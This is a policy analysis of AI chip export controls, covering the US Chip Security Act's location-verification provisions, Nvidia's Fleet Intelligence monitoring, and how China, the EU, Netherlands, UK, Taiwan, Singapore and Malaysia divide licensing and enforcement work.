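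The June text also changes what the check must establish. The 2025 bills required a licence holder to tell BIS about credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place on its licence, or with a different user. Under the June text, the check must establish whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that the Secretary adds. If a data centre in Singapore secretly moved its chips to Thailand, the 2025 bills would have required a report, but the chips could pass the check in the June text. They would also pass if a Chinese-controlled company took them over in Singapore, though the company might still be breaking existing export rules.

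The technology is precise enough for the easier question. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds to a landmark server in Singapore is within about 1,000 km of it. That range is far too wide to confirm an address, but it rules out mainland China.

The 2025 bills also told Commerce to study ways of verifying a chip's workload and of altering illicitly acquired chips. Neither item was in the August draft, which added that nothing in the Act should be read as requiring a kill switch, geofencing or a hardware-based location mechanism. The June text keeps all three limits but rewords the last to cover location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses limit what the Act directs the Secretary to do without taking away Commerce's powers under other laws.

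The last change weakened the reporting duty. According to the passage Rehman quotes, the March text called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails. In June, "includes" became "may include." If Commerce leaves the duty out, a company could learn that 500 chips have stopped responding and have no duty under this Act to tell anyone. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would have BIS pay whistleblowers a share of the fines from smuggling cases. It is not one of the three chip bills that leaders cleared for the defence package.

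Timing in the June text works like this. If the President signed the Act on 20 December 2026:

- Commerce would start its first assessment the same day.
- It would report to Congress by 18 July 2027 on the mechanisms it plans to propose.
- It would publish proposed regulations by 16 September 2027.
- It would issue a final rule, and the requirement would apply, by 20 December 2027.
- It would finish the first assessment of improvements by 20 December 2028, and could then take up to two years to require them.

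The original 180-day deadline would have fallen on 18 June 2027, a month before the June text requires the first report. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that better mechanisms might not be mandatory until four years after enactment. That is the worst case, because Commerce could act before its deadlines. But the first requirement may only use techniques that are feasible at enactment. On a strict reading, a method that engineers perfect in the spring of 2027 would have to wait for the second round.

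Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, lengthened the deadlines. The one-year deadline and the choice of methods were already in the August 2025 draft, so the association's public letter against the bill, dated March 2026, cannot have caused those changes, though earlier private lobbying might have. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback.

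### What nobody has been told to do

The bills' official title mentions issuing "standards", but none of the texts requires Commerce to publish an engineering standard. The June version calls for "reliable verification" and "significant confidence" but gives no number for either. Someone has to decide how often a chip must respond, how many landmarks must agree and how many missed replies count as a failure. Commerce could set these rules in its regulations or ask NIST, which none of the texts mentions, to work them out.

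The June text also doesn't require an independent laboratory to attack a sample chip before Commerce accepts a mechanism. Commerce must examine how easily someone could tamper with each mechanism and estimate what it would cost to defeat it on a large scale, but it could do both using published research and interviews with manufacturers. Research centres are listed only among those to consult.

The texts also do not mention signing keys. The June version refers to a "trusted landmark server" without specifying who has to trust it or who should run it. If Nvidia runs the server and issues the keys, Commerce will have to trust the company that sells the chips. If the government does, foreign customers will have more reason to worry about back doors.

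The Act only partly settles who holds the data. Commerce may keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, but does not have to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help enforcement now and could help to verify a treaty later. A bracketed note in the August 2025 draft, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", shows that the drafters had not decided what the record was for. The June text partly resolves this by listing information about the security mechanism and the end user. It also carries over the 2018 law's confidentiality provision for export-control information. Commerce must invite public comment on how companies should share such information securely.

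Similarly, the June text allows "periodic on-site audits" without naming the auditor. It could be a BIS officer, the chip seller or a firm that the data centre pays. Rehman objects that regular visits give the owner time to prepare, unlike nuclear inspections, which can come at short notice. But the word "periodic" does not forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its rule.

A company that fails a check has no clear route of appeal. Suppose a damaged undersea cable causes 2,000 chips in Jakarta to miss their checks. Any reporting rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. If BIS still suspects diversion, the Act provides no hearing to dispute the reading and no neutral engineer to examine it. The June text also applies section 1762 of the 2018 law, which exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the ordinary process of judicial review, so in practice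 the company would have to persuade BIS itself.

### From the committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House's select committee on China, in arguing for the bill, cited two sets of smuggling charges and its own finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The newer charges, also from March 2026, concerned chips worth billions of dollars.

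Sponsors then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They had also tried this in 2025, but that year's bill became law without the measure. On 14 July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked debate on the new bill over military action involving Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version on 22 July. Güngör (2026), in *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill*, reports the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk reports 219 to 206.

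By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The AI Overwatch Act covers chip sales, and the Match Act covers chipmaking machines. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to get all three provisions into the final bill. President Trump had not endorsed them, but his officials were commenting on the drafts.

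Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved the package on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the President had to sign it.

### The AI Action Plan and the AI Overwatch Act

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 divided the work differently. It asked the Commerce Department and two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, to explore location verification together, with help from industry. The Plan set no deadline and put none of them in charge of settling disagreements.

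The Act's sponsors present it as a way of carrying out the Plan, as John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, did on the day of the committee vote. The Act takes up the Plan's idea, but it gives the decision to Commerce alone and replaces the two White House offices with State, Defense and Energy as advisers. The White House can still step in, as it did with the remote-access rule of November 2026.

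The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role than the Chip Security Act does. The early House version gave two congressional committees 30 days to review licences for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries, and let Congress block a sale. Under the Chip Security Act, Congress receives reports and advance notice of a waiver but has no vote on a particular mechanism or shipment.

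The AI Overwatch Act would also ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months. Other reports give different periods, and the length will not be certain until the bill's text is final.

It would also affect rented compute. Eastland describes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres, and The Korea Times reports that the White House added language on this. If the provisions become law, BIS will have a much stronger legal basis for its November rule, which currently depends on treating a new rental as a change in a chip's end use. The Chip Security Act's location checks would not help with remote use.

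### Nvidia runs the check and BIS audits it

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which sends readings from a customer's chips to the company, gives some idea of how a seller-run scheme would work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program that only reads data from the chips. They see their equipment on a dashboard, sorted by site. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* notes that the program also records power use, temperature and software versions, and cannot disable a chip.

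Nvidia first offered the software as an optional tool for managing data centres. Jacobs concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to use it. Nvidia later required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips. At that point Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

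On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips when BIS inspects a site. Nvidia will also send staff to check equipment after delivery. A new chief compliance officer and a new chief security officer will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

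In this arrangement, Nvidia decides which customers must take part, designs the check, issues the certificates and receives the readings. BIS later compares the records with what it finds. This lets a government with few inspectors save staff time, and Nvidia knows its own hardware better than any official does. But Nvidia earns money from the sales that a failed check would call into question. BIS can judge the records properly only if it can see the raw readings, count chips on site and find out which customers Nvidia left out.

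A shell company that buys servers through a reseller and never rents them out may not count as a neocloud. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse, and according to TecnoAndroid, it has not given a starting date or said exactly how audits will check locations. Customers have installed the software on more than 100,000 processors, but that figure does not measure how many smuggled chips the software has found.

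Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the Chip Security Act as a ping-based check if Commerce accepts the company's servers as trusted landmarks. Nvidia could not easily use the attestation option for chips it has sold, because the customer controls and operates them. The June text permits Commerce to approve Nvidia's system as it stands, ask for an outside test or require servers that someone else runs, so Commerce would have to decide which to do.

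### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster's main reply is that Nvidia's staff privately assured him that tracking is feasible. He recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. His account is weak evidence on its own because there is nothing in writing.

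Nvidia's conduct is better evidence, since the company now requires some customers to use location software as a condition of doing business. The association's word "untested" is still partly fair when an owner is trying to deceive the software. But the June text is less demanding than that objection implies, because a company could comply through audits if pings proved unreliable.

The industry also worries about losing sales to foreign chipmakers whose products carry no such checks. The June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year and lets it waive any part of the Act. Commerce must first consult State, Defense and Energy and find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have not dealt with the foreign chips. Cost alone would not justify a waiver, but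 Commerce would decide whether all three conditions were met. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision. The August 2025 draft required seven days' notice and allowed a waiver only after Commerce had tried to bring the foreign chips under American controls.

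## How do other governments divide the work?

Most governments in the AI chip trade leave export licensing to a trade ministry, a foreign ministry or customs, with advice from their security services. China is the main exception because it is concerned about imports of foreign chips as well as its own exports. Its internet regulator can investigate foreign chips for hidden functions, and its planning ministry decides which companies may buy them.

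Each government's main task depends on where it sits in the supply chain.

| Government | Place in the supply chain | Who licenses | What security services and police do | Who settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Buys foreign chips and makes its own | Planning ministry for purchases of foreign AI chips, commerce ministry for exports | Warn of back doors and take part in security reviews | Party and state leaders |
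| Netherlands | Makes chipmaking machines | Foreign ministry, through customs | Advise on suspicious buyers | Cabinet |
| United Kingdom | Designs chips and hosts data centres | Business and trade department | Advise on sensitive computer technology | Ministers |
| Taiwan | Manufactures the most advanced chips | Economics ministry | Investigate theft of chip technology | Cabinet |
| Singapore | Trades chips and hosts data centres | Customs | Investigate fraud by buyers | Cabinet |
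| Malaysia | Hosts data centres | Trade ministry | Investigate suspected offences | Cabinet |

Export laws control where goods go and who receives them, but they don't ordinarily require chipmakers to build in particular functions. A government that wanted location checks or operating licences would therefore have to give an agency separate authority to require them, as Congress is trying to do with the Chip Security Act.

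### China's five ministries

Five Chinese bodies have a say over foreign AI chips:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, questions suppliers about security and runs cybersecurity reviews.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, approves purchases.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asks companies what they plan to buy and presses them to consider Chinese chips.
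- The Ministry of Commerce licenses China's own exports and answers Washington in trade disputes.
- The General Administration of Customs stops or releases shipments at the border.

Officials often use "window guidance", privately telling companies what to do without publishing a rule. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, so the division of work is less certain than the list suggests.

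The CAC's security review is better documented. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains how the government can start a review itself. Thirteen ministries, including the NDRC and the Ministry of State Security, belong to the review system. If they believe a product may affect national security, the review office asks the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, for permission to begin. If the product fails, operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, can no longer buy it.

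In 2023, for example, the CAC announced a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March and failed the company on 21 May. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and private companies with no such obligation became wary of buying them.

### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to sell in China under US export rules. The United States blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that some foreign chips and devices might contain back doors (hidden means of access or control). Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting documents, as China Daily's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports.

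The CAC gave two reasons. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly disclosed that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The CAC's statement did not name the experts or cite any test of an H20. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier and was far from becoming law. The H20 did not have to comply with it, but the bill had already given the CAC grounds to question the chip.

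A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia could have been fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the suspected violations. The greater threat was that a formal review would follow and end the way Micron's had.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening. The next day it told China Daily that its chips had no back doors for remote access or control (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*). A few days later it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at American policymakers as much as at Beijing. The company argued that a built-in off-switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. It accepted optional software, such as a "find my phone" feature, because the user controls it.

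That difference is real, but it has narrowed since Nvidia began requiring some cloud providers to use its location software. Only an independent examination of the hardware and firmware, not Nvidia's word, could settle the original question, and even a careful examination might miss something.

The timing suggests that the CAC had motives besides security. On 15 July, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which retells a Financial Times report, says senior officials found this insulting. Within a week, and before the summons, the CAC told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders. MIIT repeated the message, and the NDRC asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether.

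Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* adds that the halt was to last until the government finished a national security review. Geopolitechs stressed on the day of the summons that no formal review had begun. The lack of a formal review may have mattered little to the companies, since they risked substantial fines if they ignored the CAC.

Some evidence also points to a genuine security concern. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and national security work, where a back door would do the most damage. But the restrictions soon spread to other products. In September the CAC told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With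 AI Uses* (2025). Global Trade Alert's list of trade restrictions (2025) includes a reported government ban in November on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres.

### From the regulator to the planners

China's treatment of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, shows the planning ministry taking over. The United States formally cleared the H200 for export to China in January 2026. That same week, Chinese customs told its agents that the chip could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. A source in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* called this "basically a ban for now".

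It lasted about two weeks. By the end of the month Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. But in May Nvidia had still not delivered any, and buyers had pulled back after new guidance from the government.

One reported reason was that H200 chips must pass through US territory so that the US government can legally collect its 25% share of sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips sold this way. The arrangement had apparently given the CAC a new basis for its old suspicion.

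In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, together 5% of the number approved in January. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by then the NDRC was approving each purchase separately. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, attributes the policy to Beijing's competing aims of giving its leading developers enough compute for training and ensuring that Chinese chipmakers have customers. ByteDance and Tencent could use more of their chips in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, but the city is short of power and data-centre space. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval in November.

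MIIT's role seems to be gathering information. The Standard's *China signals approval for ByteDance, Alibaba to buy Nvidia chips* reports that MIIT recently asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 chips they planned to buy, though Reuters could not confirm this.

A Chinese company that wants an H200 needs permission from two governments. BIS must license the export, and the NDRC must approve the purchase. BIS's reviews follow a published timetable, but a buyer whose application stalls at the NDRC has no comparable timetable to rely on.

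Chinese officials probably weigh the risk that the H200 could be shut down from abroad against other concerns, and accept it where they need computing power most. Beijing would be unlikely to let its two largest internet companies train on the chip if it believed a foreign shutdown was possible. The CAC can object to an on-chip control in a foreign product, but this is a different power from writing one for Chinese chips.

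### The European Union and the Netherlands

The European Union regulates AI models centrally and leaves chip exports to its member states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

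Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Although both are stated in terms of computing power, the EU threshold and the American rule on rentals measure different things. BIS counts the capacity that restricted companies can use at once, and its limit is about 758 H100 chips. The AI Act counts the total work that went into one model. Training typically uses perhaps 40% of an H100's peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second:

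- 758 chips × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

A Chinese company that rented just enough chips to trigger the American rule would have to run them for more than a year before it reached the European threshold. The AI Office also has no list of who owns chips and mostly learns about large training runs from the developers.

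Exports fall under a separate law, the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. The EU keeps a common list of controlled goods, and national authorities decide on each licence. If another member state has refused a sale, an authority must consult that state before approving it. The authority can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other states and the Commission. A member state can also control goods that aren't on the common list for reasons of public security.

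The Netherlands used that power for chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. In September 2023 the Dutch government began also requiring licences for some of ASML's older machines, if they could align one layer of a chip on another to within 1.5 nanometres. A year later it extended the requirement to less precise models. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government for licences it had previously needed from the US government.

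To sell such a machine to a factory in China, ASML applies to the customs service's import and export office, which handles the paperwork. The foreign ministry assesses whether the machine could support military production or threaten Dutch security. A joint unit of the civilian and military intelligence services can report what it knows about the buyer. The responsible minister decides, though the cabinet can take up politically sensitive cases. ASML can object to a refusal and then go to court, which gives it a clearer route of appeal than American exporters have.

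The technical requirement in this system is a measurement of the machine, which a ministry wrote into a regulation. ASML does not have to add a function that reports the machine's location. The AI Act does not require such a function in chips either, and its cybersecurity duty applies to the developer and the model.

The split leaves a gap. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in a Dutch data centre, trains a model above the EU threshold and offers it only in China. The export officials have no shipment to license because no chip leaves the Netherlands, and the AI Office has no model on the European market to supervise. If the chips are American, the November rule may cover the rental, and BIS would then be the only one of the three authorities with a clear decision to make.

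### The United Kingdom

The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, handles British export licences. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence advise on each sensitive case, and the business secretary is legally responsible for the decision. Customs officers investigate breaches. In April 2024 Britain added quantum computers and some advanced semiconductor technologies to its national control list.

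The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It advises the licensing unit on sensitive communications and computer technology, and it has long experience of examining hardware that the government does not fully trust. From 2010 Huawei ran a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared British staff inspected its telecoms equipment. An oversight board chaired by the head of the cyber centre reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. Over several years, inspectors with access to the equipment had found serious engineering faults, but their work had not made the equipment trustworthy. A laboratory may likewise be unable to certify an AI chip once and for all.

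The AI Security Institute belongs to a third department, for science and technology. It tests what advanced models can do, usually by agreement with their developers, and does not license chips or approve training runs. A British scheme for on-chip controls would need the cyber centre's knowledge of hardware, the institute's knowledge of AI training and the joint unit's legal power over exports. The three report to different ministers, so the prime minister or the cabinet would have to put one of them in charge.

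### Taiwan

Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia designs, so Taiwanese officials can act before a chip reaches a distributor. The International Trade Administration, part of the economics ministry, licenses exports of "strategic high-tech commodities". In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to its list of foreign companies that Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply.

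Taiwan's government is concerned about losing its chip manufacturing know-how, and several bodies help protect it. The science and technology council keeps a list of core technologies that includes advanced chip production, and the economics ministry reviews large investments abroad. The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau pursues people suspected of passing chip secrets to China.

A manufacturer sees the full design of a chip, but the design may not reveal who the chip is for. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. A location check built into the chip could not have prevented this, because the designer chooses the chip's functions and could have left the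 check out.

### Singapore

Singapore Customs licenses strategic goods that leave the country or pass through it. The government prosecutes people who lie to get around other countries' export rules, though it does not see itself as the enforcer of those rules. In February 2025 police charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Because the charge was fraud, prosecutors did not need to prove a breach of American law.

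Singapore's investigations of chip smuggling depend on evidence from abroad. On 12 November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (The Straits Times, *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). Twelve days later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed on the Entity List. American officials may have had good reasons to protect their evidence, but Singapore would struggle to build a criminal case without it.

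### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, including chips that are only passing through. The trade ministry introduced the requirement under pressure from the US government, adding to the controls in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips.

Exit permits are hard to enforce unless officials know what came in. If a data centre imports 4,000 chips and 1,000 leave in unmarked crates, the permit records show nothing unusual. Customs can search its import declarations afterwards, as it began doing for Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in November 2026. Malaysian rules also did not require data centres to reveal their customers. According to The Straits Times, people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves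 the Chinese market.

On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI processors they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know which operators and large cloud companies were behind each site. Fifty-five of the 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating.

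Power use is a crude check on the number of chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips need roughly 1.25 megawatts. Losing them would cut a 50-megawatt data centre's maximum load by 2.5%, which ordinary changes in customer use could easily hide. Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA, calls it "virtually impossible" to count processors from power consumption alone. It also notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

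Johari later narrowed the plan so that operators will have to declare only processors subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This makes the power figures even less useful, because a site could attribute unexplained electricity use to chips it does not have to declare.

The work is spread over at least five Malaysian bodies:

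- The trade ministry issues exit permits and is collecting information about data centres' customers.
- The Digital Ministry is drafting the data-centre bill and reviewing whether existing laws can punish illegal re-exports.
- Customs checks whether imported chips have left the country.
- The police, under the Home Ministry, investigate suspected crimes.
- The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which seeks foreign investment, passes warnings to data-centre operators.

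The government's handling of Speedmatrix shows that the division of work is still unsettled. On 10 November Johari said the company was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying two days later that he could not see what law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. The next day, his ministry said it was checking with customs and had not cleared anyone. By 24 November he was referring questions about a police investigation to the Home Minister. Megaspeed says it takes American export law extremely seriously.

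Johari's remark about the law fairly described the problem with rentals. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If so, the chips could have stayed in Malaysia, which would satisfy every rule on chips leaving the country. YTL says that reports that its data centres helped transfer chips to Chinese customers are "completely untrue", and that it supplied only space, power, cooling and connections. A data centre owner that supplies only these may not know who is using its tenant's machines. Counting imported chips would not reveal a loan like the one reported in The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), in which an Alibaba subsidiary financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its equipment as security.

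The ministry told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that it did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. It was still asking Washington to clarify the November rule, whose deadline for existing data centres falls in February. The Digital Ministry expects to present its bill to Parliament in 2027. BIS will probably have to decide the first Malaysian applications without the records the law is meant to create.

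Malaysia has strong reasons to be careful with the industry, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The trade ministry both seeks that investment and polices the chips. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, the ministry had the investment authority advise operators not to host or serve them, but this was not an order. The ministry also had to correct the American list, which had entered PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. The company is Indonesian, and the investment authority had no record of it as an operator or tenant in Malaysia.

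## What is the case for one lead agency?

The main argument for one lead agency is that a single body should have the authority to make decisions about AI chips and be accountable for the results. Congress could give an existing office the final say or merge several offices into a new agency. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a merger in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The new agency would combine BIS with the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions, the Pentagon office that reviews export licences and a State Department office for export control cooperation. It would report to one cabinet official or to the President, and it would belong to the intelligence community. It would also have its own law-enforcement powers and the power to set up systems to track goods through the supply chain.

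The Commission believes the present division of work "dilutes accountability and prioritization". Officials in a merged agency would be responsible for the problem and have a reason to put enforcement first. But naming an existing office as the lead would be much easier and would also bring several of the benefits that advocates expect from a merger.

### What one agency could do better

Accountability matters most in choosing which chips to control. If one agency wrote and issued the rules, a congressional committee would know whom to summon when a threshold proved too high or too low. A single agency would help less with criminal cases, because the Justice Department would still decide whether to prosecute. The agency also couldn't answer for a decision if the President overruled it or gave the drafting to someone else, as happened with the November 2026 rule on rented compute.

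Chipmakers would gain most from having one agency write the technical standard. Suppose Commerce required firmware that the maker can update to fix flaws, while Defense required firmware that nobody can change after sale. No chip could meet both requirements, and the maker would need the conflict resolved before its engineers started work.

Conflicting agency rules have put exporters at a disadvantage before. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes two companies that exported the same explosive detectors. One applied to the State Department for licences, while the other had a ruling from Commerce that let it ship to most countries without a licence. The second company could fill orders faster until State ruled that the detectors fell under its controls.

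Export licensing needs less uniformity, since officials may want monthly inspections in one country and yearly reports in another. An American lead agency also could not decide what other governments require, so a chip that met its standard could still fail a Chinese security review.

The argument about scarce staff applies mainly to testing. Few engineers can attack a chip in a laboratory, and the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need only ten more employees for the whole Chip Security Act. If Congress divided ten engineers equally among five agencies, each would have two people to cover cryptography, firmware, network measurement and physical tampering. One team of ten could cover all four. The argument is weaker for investigations, which need customs officers at ports and agents in many cities.

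A single agency could also respond faster to a flaw in chips already in use, especially if it held the signing keys. Suppose researchers learn how to copy the private key from one model of chip, and 40,000 of these chips are abroad. Officials would have to confirm the attack, warn the manufacturer, stop trusting the old keys and decide whether to halt further sales. If four departments each took 30 days, the decision would take 120 days if they worked one after another, or 30 if they worked at the same time and agreed. An agency with authority to act alone might need only a few days.

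Even if a lead agency decided quickly, the manufacturer would still have to write new firmware and the owners would have to install it. A hasty decision to reject the old keys could also lock out honest customers. A slower decision may be better when choosing which chips to control, because a mistake there can affect thousands of sales.

Advocates also expect a lead agency to leave fewer gaps between one agency's work and the next, and the best evidence is from enforcement. GAO's *Export Controls* (2010) describes two such gaps found by a 2006 audit. The Justice Department did not systematically tell State or Commerce how criminal export cases ended, so a licensing officer might not learn of a conviction. Customs officers added up the shipments under each State licence to check that the exporter stayed within its limit, but did not do so for Commerce licences. An exporter with a Commerce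 licence for 1,000 items could therefore have shipped 1,500 in several consignments without customs noticing. Justice had begun sending quarterly reports by 2010, but the customs gap remained.

A merger would not close gaps in the law. If BIS lacks the power to regulate rented compute, a larger agency with the same powers would lack it too.

### The reform of 2010

The Obama administration came closest to creating a single agency. The President ordered a review of export controls in August 2009, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates presented the plan in April 2010. At the time, companies applied to State to export weapons, to Commerce for dual-use goods and to Treasury for many sales to sanctioned countries. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative* reported that the government had issued almost 130,000 licences in the previous year and that none of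 the three main licensing agencies saw the others' licences.

Gates (2010), in *Complete Text of Secretary Gates' Export Control Reform Speech*, accepted that the system was meant to provide checks and balances but said that in practice it caused confusion. Exporters could try one agency after another until they got the answer they wanted. One man intentionally exported, without a licence, a controlled carbon composite used in the nose cones of intercontinental missiles. He escaped prosecution by producing conflicting rulings from two agencies. Another dispute over jurisdiction delayed new screening equipment for airports. Gates's case is more persuasive because the division of power he opposed gave his own department a check on Commerce.

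The audits contain broader evidence of delay. A company that was unsure which department controlled its product could ask State for a ruling, and State was supposed to answer within 95 days. GAO examined 802 rulings from October 1997 to May 2001 and found that:

- 62% took longer than 95 days, and the median was 118 days
- Commerce and Defense gave conflicting advice in 35% of the cases where both responded
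- these conflicts added a median of 51 days
- State had put 33 requests about space equipment on hold, most of them since 1999, because it disagreed with Commerce about what a new law covered.

One company waited more than a year for State to rule that its product fell under Commerce's control, and in the meantime it could not compete for a large contract in China. In 2007, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, the two departments still had not clearly determined which of them controlled certain sensitive items.

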